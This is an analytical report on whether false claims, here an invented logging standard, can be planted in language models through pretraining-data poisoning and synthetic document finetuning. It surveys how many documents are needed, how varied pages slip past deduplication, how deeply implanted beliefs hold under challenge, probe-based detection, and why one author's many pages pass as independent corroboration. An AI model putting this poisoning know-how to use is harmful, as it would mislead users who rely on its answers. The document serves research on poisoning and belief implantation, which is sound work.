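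A fine-tuning experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models learned from planted examples to answer in German when the prompt concerned someone called Michael. With 500 planted examples, adding clean ones eventually weakened the effect, starting when the average batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment) contained less than one planted example. Strangely, clean data was also necessary. Training on 5,000 planted examples alone produced no effect, however long it went on. Souly and colleagues' attack worked even though planted documents were far scarcer than that, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the near-constant number is a regularity in certain experiments and might not hold elsewhere.

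A more serious weakness is that the comparison between a name and a trigger holds only when the name is in the prompt, as a trigger would be. It holds when an engineer asks what Standard X requires. But the engineer in the running example asks, "Which timestamp format must my logs use?" That question contains only common words, so every additional page about syslog or ISO 8601 competes with the planted ones. For this question, the number of planted documents would probably have to grow with the corpus, as researchers used to assume.

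Even when the question includes the name, describing a standard is more complicated than producing gibberish. Any random tokens will do for gibberish, but to describe Standard X, a model has to connect the name with an issuer, a date, a format and the systems the standard applies to. Souly and colleagues treat gibberish as a trivial case, in which the trigger makes the output collapse. They name belief manipulation as one of only two attacks in the literature that work differently, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Later research has not settled this. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) still tests its predictions on gibberish and on switching languages.

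However, more facts do not necessarily require more documents. A single page can give the issuer, the date and the format, so 250 pages could present each of them 250 times. The model has also already learned from text about thousands of real standards what kind of organisation issues them and what a timestamp looks like, so it only has to learn which details belong to the new name. Only experiments that plant facts can show whether that takes 250 documents or 25,000.

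### Experiments with preferences and facts

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to this in pretraining, but they used far more text. They invented 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest, and 50 biased product comparisons. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison. They planted dialogues based on 40 of these questions and kept the other 10 for testing. They counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. The models still favoured the planted answers by this measure after post-training, as the first section described.

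Their corpus had 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1% comes to 100 million planted tokens, nearly 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack could survive post-training at 0.001%, but they tried this only with gibberish, so their results on beliefs don't cover shares below 0.1%.

Graf and colleagues tested part of the lower range by planting text that favoured one brand in each of three rival pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). Without planted text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen brands in 52.5% of test comparisons. Planting one training token in a thousand (a token poison rate of 0.1%) raised this by 19.0 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference from a clean model was only 2.6 points.

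The same runs can also test whether the absolute amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be calculated from the model's size and poison rate. The table lists some of the runs in order of planted tokens.

| Planted tokens (approx.) | Model size | Token poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
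|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
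| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, similar amounts of planted text mostly produced similar shifts across models of very different sizes. About 270,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much clean text. The shifts were less similar at 520,000 and 600,000 tokens. Still, this is some evidence that Souly and colleagues' finding extends from gibberish to preferences, at least when the corpus grows with the model.

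While 420,000 tokens reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, the 520,000 tokens in the fifth row moved a preference by 11 points. Beyond a few million tokens, extra text moved the preference very little further. The planted text had only 40 different examples for each pair of brands, so at 520,000 tokens each example must have appeared hundreds of times. Varied pages might teach a model more or less than this repetitive text did.

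Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models. The test used 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs, so a remaining shift of two or three points could be mostly noise. The format of the planted text also mattered. The results above come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed all speaker labels, the largest model still moved by 18.2 points in pretraining, but after fine-tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model. Pages about Standard X would have no speaker labels either. Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken what a model has learned, however. In one set of tests in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model worked in 1.1% of attempts after pretraining and 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning.

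Preferences between famous companies are an imperfect stand-in for an invented standard, since the model's training data already includes a great deal about those companies. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to help copyright holders prove that a developer trained on their work. The method hides documents about an invented thing among the protected text and later checks whether a model has learned about it. The main example was Heritage Pie, a supposed Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya.

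To find out whether a model had picked up the invention, they compared its loss on the planted facts with its loss on 1,000 alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie that comes from France and contains turkey. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low loss means that the text looks familiar. They expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (loss on the planted facts − mean loss on the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

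A z-score of −1.7 or lower would arise by chance about 5% of the time. In a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, the planted facts reached this threshold at every document length tested once there were 256 or more documents.

The similarity to Souly and colleagues' 250 is probably a coincidence. In this small corpus, 256 documents made up almost 0.1% of the text, a share hundreds of times larger than in the 13-billion-parameter run. When Cui and colleagues increased the corpus to as much as a billion tokens and kept the same model, the planted facts left a weaker trace. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that a constant number of documents is enough to plant a fact. It may still be compatible with the table above, since the model there grew along with the corpus. Apertus was trained on so much text for its size that a commercial model trained the same way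 may be closer to Cui and colleagues' case, in which only the corpus grew. But Cui and colleagues' models were trained on only a few tokens per parameter, far fewer than any finished model, so extending the trend is risky.

A z-score of −1.7 is also a weak test. A model that passes it assigns the planted details a higher probability than the alternatives, but might not produce them when someone asks. Passing is enough for a copyright holder who wants to know whether the model was trained on their documents, but the inventor of Standard X needs the model to give the name and the details in an answer.

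Cui and colleagues varied several features of the documents. Some of what they found bears directly on a coordinated set:

- Longer documents reached the threshold with fewer copies, but with many documents the length made no difference.
- Facts inserted into existing pages left about as strong a trace as facts in documents of their own.
- Identical copies left a stronger trace than documents in varied styles, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries and forum threads. With enough documents, the gap mostly closed.
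- Some invented subjects were harder to teach than others when there were few documents. All four that they tried left a clear trace when there were many.

They also report that an invention with more independent attributes left a stronger trace. This is partly a result of the measure, so it does not fully answer the objection that a standard consists of many facts. With four attributes, most alternatives differ from the planted version in several places, which makes them easier to tell apart from it. The z-score could therefore improve even if the model learned each attribute no better than before. Still, the result gives no sign that additional facts interfere with one another.

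The variety of styles matters because developers remove repeated text, a step called deduplication. Cui and colleagues tried two standard deduplication methods. One removed about half of the identical passages they had planted for comparison, but neither caught their varied documents about Heritage Pie. If an inventor wrote an overview, a forum thread and a paper about Standard X, the model would learn somewhat less from each document, but more of the documents would remain in the training data. These tests covered only deduplication, and quality filters could still reject the pages.

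For a more realistic test, Cui and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 100 million tokens, mixed with 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie, and then fine-tuned it on trivia questions. The z-score barely weakened, from −5.4 to −4.6. The model answered plain questions about the pie with the right attribute 76.5% of the time.

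This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn about an invented thing from around a thousand documents and answer questions about it. But the conditions made the pie easier to learn and retain. The documents made up roughly half a percent of that last stage of training, and almost no clean text came after them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Pages about Standard X would be scattered through the whole corpus, with trillions of tokens before and after them. A round of trivia questions is also much milder than a commercial model's post-training.

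### A new name and a known fact

Heritage Pie survived fine-tuning, but the brand preferences mostly did not. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that nothing else in the training data mentioned Heritage Pie, so nothing countered what the model had learned, whereas a preference for Citroen had to compete with all the other training data about Renault. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to compare companies more evenly.

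Overwriting a known fact seems even harder. Churina and colleagues reversed most of a model's answers only when planted text made up at least half of the training material. At first, the affected models justified the false answers in coherent prose. With further training on the planted text, they kept the false answers but their language broke down into repetition, which a developer would notice long before releasing the model. Zhang and colleagues shifted models toward false comparisons with a much smaller share of planted text, but their test measured only which of two answers the model rated more probable. It did not require the model to give up the true answer entirely.

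Of the two claims in the running example, the claim that Body B issued Standard X would therefore take fewer planted pages. If Heritage Pie is a fair guide, hundreds of documents in the corpus might have a slight effect on a model, and a thousand or more might let it answer questions about the claim. At the 5.5% pass rate assumed above for the inventor's own pages, getting a thousand documents into the corpus would mean publishing about 18,000 pages. That would be a lot to write by hand, but a language model could manage it. The true figure for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could be many times higher.

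No experiment has measured how many pages it takes to implant the other claim, that logs must follow Standard X. Graf and colleagues were trying only to tip the balance between two rivals, and in their largest model, 52 million planted tokens left a shift of 2.6 points after fine-tuning. Publishing more pages might not be enough to change the answer given to an engineer who never mentions Standard X by name.

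A full-scale test may already exist. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers deliberately put harmless planted text into large training runs to see what happens to it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test, in which they added false facts about Pokémon to the corpus to see whether these would replace the correct information. They used 50 documents in three formats for each fact. The team does not appear to have published the results.

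A positive result would be striking because 50 documents is half the number that failed to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the false facts had to compete with everything that fans have written about Pokémon. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Fifty documents might be too few, or facts the model has already learned might be too hard to replace. The training method might also be responsible. The developers used the Goldfish objective, which strongly suppresses word-for-word recall, according to the later conference version of *Apertus*. Because the test concerns overwriting existing facts, even a clear failure would leave open whether 50 documents can teach a model a new name.

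The training data for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is better suited to that question. It contains 60,000 documents, 0.01% of the total, intended for experiments on poisoning and belief. Some describe the science of fictional universes. The researchers did not run the experiments for that paper, but they released the documents with the rest of the data, along with a list of what each group was meant to test. Anyone who trains a model on this data could ask it about a science that exists nowhere else, which is much closer to asking about Standard X than any test with Citroen or Mount Everest.

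## When a model can be said to believe the standard exists

After training on documents about Heritage Pie, a model could answer questions about the invented dessert. It may have learned only which words go with the name, as a pupil can recite a formula without being able to use it. Standard X would do more damage if a model also acted on it, for example by writing timestamps in the invented format when an engineer asks for a logging program without mentioning standards.

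*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) counts a model as believing a claim if the model consistently acts as if the claim were true. This practical definition leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does. It also makes belief a matter of degree, because a model can act on a claim in one setting and ignore it in another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) calls this degree belief depth. It tests whether a model uses the claim in loosely related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and how its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) compare with those for true statements.

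### How researchers implant a false fact

Both teams used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means further training of a finished model on machine-written documents that all take a chosen fact for granted. They developed it for safety research. A laboratory could teach a model a false account of how staff monitor it and see whether it misbehaves, or replace what it knows about a dangerous subject with plausible errors. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described the method in April 2025. Slocum and colleagues tested a refined version that October, which works as follows:

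1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a finished chatbot model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

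The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model trains on some 20 million tokens that support a single fact.

In one of the descriptions, financial traders supposedly place their orders at price levels derived from the Fibonacci sequence without realising it. The description credits the discovery to a researcher called Elena Marconi, cites an institute's analysis of 14 million trades and adds that a Swiss hedge fund used the discovery to improve its predictions. A coordinated set of documents for Standard X would have a similar structure, with an issuer, a committee and companies that comply.

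### Four degrees of plausibility

A false fact should be harder to implant if it contradicts much of what the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues therefore sorted 24 false facts into four classes. Two of the classes depend on the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example | What the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts it |
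| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on closer inspection |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event, but no general knowledge that rules it out |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |

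They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For comparison, they tried mechanistic editing, which directly changes a model's internal numbers so that a name leads to a different fact. This method did badly throughout, and the inventor of Standard X could not use it without access to the model.

The other comparison was prompting, in which they put the most convincing false account they could generate into the model's instructions. Prompting is more relevant to Standard X, because a chatbot that has just retrieved a planted page also has the claim only in its input.

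### Using the fact without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model had done more than memorise a fact by setting tasks that depend on the fact but don't ask for it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better.

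After SDF, the models usually acted on the false fact in such tasks, unless the fact was egregious. The model trained on the Fibonacci documents recommended psychology courses for a finance degree and cited Marconi's research, although the question mentioned neither Marconi nor Fibonacci. Every training document was in English, but the models' answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean followed the false facts as often as their English answers did.

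An equivalent test for Standard X would be to ask the model for a logging program, a list of what an auditor would check in server logs, or an estimate of how long a company would need to convert its old logs. A model that believed the standard existed would use its format in the program and treat the conversion as necessary.

Success on direct questions doesn't guarantee belief, as Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capital cities showed. Slocum and colleagues' models may have done better because the documents spelled out the consequences of each fact in many settings. The researchers found that this variety helps models apply a fact more widely.

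The scoring makes the results look somewhat stronger than they are, because the judge skipped ambiguous answers and counted only those that took a side. When asked directly about events after the cutoff, the trained models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the untrained model about 50%. If a chatbot said it could not confirm whether Standard X exists, such a score would leave that answer out, although it would be a good answer for the engineer.

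The untrained model also favored many of the false claims about events after the cutoff. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false version the event hadn't happened. A model with no information about the event would often choose the false version, so SDF doesn't fully explain the high scores in that class.

### Keeping the fact under challenge

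Prompting did about as well as SDF on many of these tasks. But when Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, belief fell substantially after prompting and only slightly after SDF.

In another test, the researchers showed a model a passage containing its false fact and asked what was wrong with the passage. One model had been trained to believe that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. The researchers told this model that a model with false beliefs had written the passage, but it quibbled over a detail about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated the false result. Most models failed in this way, except on the least plausible facts.

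The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each false fact over four turns of conversation. The model trained on the Kansas story defended it with details from the invented account, such as high turnout in rural counties. A model that had only read the story in its instructions eventually conceded that its account didn't hold together.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar gap in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its instructions, to avoid running SDF again for each new fact. On some tests it did nearly as well as models each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. But it backed down more often than those models when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

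Evidence changed the models' beliefs more than argument did. When a simulated web search in one of Slocum and colleagues' tests returned a detailed account of the true facts, belief in the false ones fell substantially. Search results that supported a false fact swayed the untrained model about as strongly, even though it had learned the opposite, so the models were not simply recognising the truth. Of all the ways the researchers presented information to a model, search results had the greatest effect and instructions the least.

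An engineer who tells a chatbot that Standard X sounds wrong would therefore probably get a confident defence of it. The chatbot would be more likely to back down if it retrieved a clear statement from Body B denying that it had issued the standard. A planted page could lead a chatbot that had never learned about Standard X to say that the standard exists.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. None consistently reduced belief. At most 10% of the reasoning traces switched between the implanted claim and the truth. When the model did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

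The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. They note that developers may not have trained models to question what they believe, and that later training could change this. Although a model can work out that an inverse cube law doesn't fit the orbits of the planets, no amount of training in reasoning would let it deduce from first principles whether an organisation has issued Standard X.

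### Reading the model's activations

A model could behave as if a claim were true while its activations still marked the claim as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations for a statement and estimate whether the statement is true. A probe of this kind has the form

P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w and b are numbers fitted to examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In effect, the probe looks for one direction in the activations along which true and false statements separate.

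The researchers fitted their standard probes to 200 true and false statements from a general-knowledge dataset. They counted an implanted fact as successful only if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Most facts passed with both SDF and prompting, except the egregious ones. Since prompted models readily abandoned the same facts when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

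In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they fitted a probe to statements about the other 59 and tested it on the remaining one. Because this adversarial probe was fitted to examples of implanted falsehoods, it could learn any common feature that distinguished them from truths. The implanted true facts were meant to keep it from simply detecting which facts came from recent, machine-written documents.

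The adversarial probes caught most of the false facts but missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it, probably because the missed facts conflict with little or nothing else the model has learned. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity has also learned a great deal of physics that contradicts this, and a probe may be able to detect the conflict. Nothing in the model's earlier training conflicts with a false report about Indonesia in 2025.

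Neither result settles what a model believes. The probes seem to have relied partly on how ordinary a statement looked, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. Even if the model believes a false fact, a probe might therefore pick it out because of the style of the documents that taught it. Conversely, a more complex classifier could find traces of a false fact that a simple probe misses.

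Sutradhar and Roger reached a compatible result by another method, translating a model's activations into words partway through its calculations and counting words such as "false" and "incorrect". After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), these words still appeared when the model processed other false facts, but not when it processed the one it had been trained on.

The corresponding test for Standard X would compare the model's activations for "Body B issued Standard X" with those for the same statement about a real Body B standard and about a fictitious one that was never planted. If the activations for Standard X were closer to those for the real standard than to those for the unplanted one, the model would have learned something specific about Standard X, not just that Body B issues standards.

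### Which class Standard X belongs to

The claim that Body B issued Standard X has to be placed among the four classes by inference. It seems closest to the facts dated after the cutoff, because nothing in the corpus contradicts it. The corpus may well include a catalogue of Body B's real standards, but that catalogue would have no entry for Standard X, and a model trained to predict the words on a page is unlikely to learn that an entry is missing. The claim is also unsurprising, since organisations regularly issue new standards.

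Slocum and colleagues found evidence for this reasoning. The probability the model assigned to each false fact before training, relative to the true one, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF later worked on most of their tests. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, predicted success much less well. A researcher could apply the first measure to a clean model to see whether "Body B issued Standard X" is as believable to the model as argued here.

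The model already knew about Indonesia and BRICS, so it only had to learn an outcome, and it often leaned towards the false one anyway. But it would have to learn the name Standard X from nothing. The comparison is therefore better evidence for how well the belief would hold up once formed than for how easily it would form.

The claim that logs must follow Standard X belongs in a less plausible class, because it contradicts what the model has learned about syslog and ISO 8601. It looks more like a subtle technical falsehood or a false account of an event before the cutoff. A model might therefore assert that Standard X exists, describe it accurately and defend it in an argument, but still write ISO 8601 timestamps when asked for a logging program.

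### Replacing a fact the model already knows

To make the requirement stick, the planted documents would have to displace existing knowledge. Churina and colleagues studied this in continued pretraining, where a developer updates a finished model by training it on newer text. They define a belief as a preference between two answers:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

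A negative value means the model assigns the false answer a higher probability. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on texts about 52 well-established facts. In the poisoned texts, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

The poisoning ratio is the share of these texts that gave the false answer. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time at a ratio of 10%, and 27–33% of the time at 50%. False answers exceeded 55% only at ratios of 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives 55% for all ratios from 50% up, which doesn't match these detailed results.) On Churina and colleagues' figures, someone inventing a standard would need to supply nearly all the text on the subject to change most of the answers.

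The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% whatever the ratio, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of giving more unclear answers. The change also tended to come suddenly after long periods of stability, so a developer who checked a model early in an update might see nothing wrong. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones.

The training material contained only statements about the 52 facts, without the ordinary text that a real update would include. Smaller models may also store such changes less firmly. Churina and colleagues got less clear answers when they asked their questions in Russian, whereas the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a much larger model carried over intact to other languages.

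### Belief or a set of habits

Critics object that a model can pass many of these tests by playing a role. In an informal replication of Wang and colleagues' work, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four main measures after a simple instruction to pretend that the false fact was true. A model that is only pretending doesn't believe the fact in any useful sense, so those measures alone cannot identify belief.

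Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their harder tests separated a model pretending to believe a false fact from one trained with SDF. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but its score fell when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When they described situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned subtle facts and those dated before the cutoff much more often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, at least for facts of moderate plausibility.

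A model may still not have one settled view. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It may be more accurate to say that such a model has a collection of habits that usually agree. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), beliefs implanted by SDF may be role-play and may not hold in every context. Finding out whether SDF has worked is also no easier than finding out what any other model believes.

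A model's habit of citing a fictitious standard can cause harm even if the model doesn't believe the standard exists. A chatbot might correctly tell an auditor that it cannot find any evidence for Standard X, then include the standard in a contract it drafts for someone else. Whether the chatbot believes in Standard X would make little difference to the person who signs the contract, but it would matter to a developer who wants to remove the falsehood, because correcting the answer to one question might not stop the chatbot from citing the standard elsewhere.

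SDF also affects related beliefs unevenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference abstract, covers models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. This conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' results on bakery budgets and finance degrees. The choice of topics may explain part of the difference, since an attitude to the gig economy has less definite consequences than an oven temperature.

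An informal experiment with truth probes found mixed results even for the cake fact. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SDF raised the estimated probability of the fact by 0.53 and that of related statements by 0.27. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probability of the fact rose by 0.38, but that of related statements barely changed. Standard X prescribes a format, so its consequences are unusually definite and it should be easier for a model to apply than most facts, but this is an untested guess.

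SDF can also affect beliefs unrelated to the implanted fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite. They compared the probability the models assigned to the word "real" for 24 real things and for fictional ones. Models each trained on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

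The most obvious test is to ask a model whether Standard X is real. The model might say yes because it had learned about Standard X, or because it had become too ready to call anything real. Asking the same question about several other invented standards that do not appear in the training data would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### From finetuning to scattered pages

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to Standard X is that SDF trains a model on a much higher concentration of synthetic documents than any outsider could arrange. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious facts needed more. If the inventor got 250 documents of the same length into a corpus, they would total 125,000 tokens. The experiments' synthetic documents also made up half the text in the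 last stage of training, a far larger share than the inventor's pages would have in a whole corpus.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such narrow training strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to reveal what the training was about. The biases can also show up in conversation. In an early version of SDF, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. Slocum and colleagues added the ordinary web pages largely to prevent this. They also began each synthetic document with a short tag so that the model would associate the subject with the tag. Their final models still brought up the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

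SDF experiments may overstate how often Standard X would come up when nobody asks about it by name. A model that had just trained on 40,000 documents about log timestamps would be primed to mention them, unlike one that had seen a few hundred such pages during pretraining.

The order of training also differs. Slocum and colleagues introduced their false facts after the model had already gone through post-training. Anything a model learned about Standard X in pretraining would still have to survive post-training, and the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues studied mostly did not survive it in their larger models.

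Some of these differences may make Standard X more likely to succeed. A model that learned the standard in pretraining would learn it alongside real standards, in the same way and from similar-looking text, and might connect it to them more naturally than a finished model could. Larger size doesn't appear to protect a model either. In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. But all of these models acquired their false beliefs through finetuning. No published experiment appears to have measured belief depth for an invented fact that a model picked up from scattered pages in pretraining and kept through post-training.

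## Why many documents from one author look like independent evidence

Ten web pages about Standard X give an engineer more reason to believe the standard exists than one page does, but only if the ten authors learned about it separately. If one person made up the standard and wrote all ten pages, the last nine add almost no evidence. Apparent corroboration is agreement among sources that look independent but share one origin.

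### What ten pages are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the difference is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the engineer gives Standard X a 1% chance of existing, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that a page describing it is three times as likely to appear if the standard exists as if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the first page raises the odds to 3 to 99, and each further independent page triples them. After five pages the standard is more likely to exist than not, and after ten the odds are about 596 to 1.

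Now suppose one author wrote all ten pages and, once they had decided to write the first, would have written the other nine whether or not the standard exists. The odds then stay at 1 to 33, a chance of about 3%. The engineer sees the same ten pages in both cases, but the odds differ by a factor of almost 20,000.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the people on each side. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. What a follower's agreement adds, once the guru's opinion is known, depends on this ratio:

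P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim true) ÷ P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim false)

A devoted follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many followers there are. For Goldman, a second person's agreement can count as evidence without complete independence, as long as that person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false, perhaps because they checked part of it.

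Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong for people who choose carefully whom to follow, since their choice is some evidence that the expert is good. But the forum users who discuss Standard X never chose to trust anyone, because the standard's inventor made them up.

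According to the philosopher Barnett, how much agreement counts as evidence depends on whether an outsider should have expected it in advance. If twenty people were certain to reach the same conclusion, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than one person's. In a coordinated set, anyone who knew about the inventor's plan could have predicted that all ten pages would agree, but the engineer doesn't know about it.

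Even a slight suspicion should make a large difference, however. Suppose each page has a 90% chance of appearing if the standard exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't, which keeps the ratio at three. An engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance that one author is behind all the pages should use this likelihood ratio:

(0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.99 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 118

The odds are about 1.2 to 1 instead of 596 to 1. If the standard doesn't exist, the chance that ten unconnected people would all describe it is about six in a million, so a single author is by far the best explanation for a false claim that appears in many documents.

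Pages about a genuine standard also share a source, so they aren't independent either. Nearly everything on the web about RFC 3339 derives, directly or indirectly, from the document that Klyne and Newman wrote. But those pages trace back to the organisation whose approval makes the standard real, while pages about Standard X trace back only to its inventor. Counting pages is therefore a poor way to find out whether a standard exists, even when it does.

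### Training adds the pages up

A language model in pretraining does nothing like this calculation. The training program only tries to reduce the model's loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding text)

The training objective adds up the log-probabilities of every token in every document. It has no term for who wrote a document, where the author got a claim or whether two documents have the same origin. Ten pages by one author therefore affect the model about as much as ten similar pages by ten authors. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the documents, which is how a statistician would treat independent documents.

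A model can learn about authorship when this helps it predict text. For example, it may predict a famous novelist's style after seeing that novelist's name. But the documents in a coordinated set have different author names and styles, and the loss does not reward the model for inferring that one person produced them all.

The model's task in training is to predict how pages about log timestamps continue. Ten pages that continue with "Standard X" are good evidence about that, whoever wrote them, so the model is not making a mistake by the standard of its training. The mistake occurs when someone treats the probable continuation as a fact about the world.

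One experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model trained on each one several times. Reading a document again provides no new evidence, yet for the more plausible false facts, belief was about as strong as with many more distinct documents. Repetition worked less well for egregious facts. With 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, belief in one of these was 50% rather than 80% on open-ended questions. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with Heritage Pie, identical copies even had a stronger effect on the model than varied documents.

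Repetition can also influence a model that reads pages just before answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting information from invented sources. Their answers favored information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this. A chatbot that retrieves one notice from Body B and several forum threads about Standard X might therefore base its answer on the threads.

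Schuster also proposes a method that reduces the bias towards repeated information by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. This would help with crude repetition, but it is less clear whether it would help against pages that make the same claim in different words and under different names.

### What makes a set of documents effective

If training doesn't account for authorship, other features must explain why some sets of documents implant a fact better than others. Slocum and colleagues tested several. In one experiment, they started with poor documents that contradicted the invented account in places, supported it only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised the documents, focusing on a different feature each time. In another experiment, they took their best documents and changed only the people,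 institutions or vocabulary.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Fewer contradictions with the invented account | Much stronger |
| Clearer, more direct support for the claim | Much stronger |
| More realistic appearance | Far less important |
| Well-known, invented or no people and institutions | No difference between the three |
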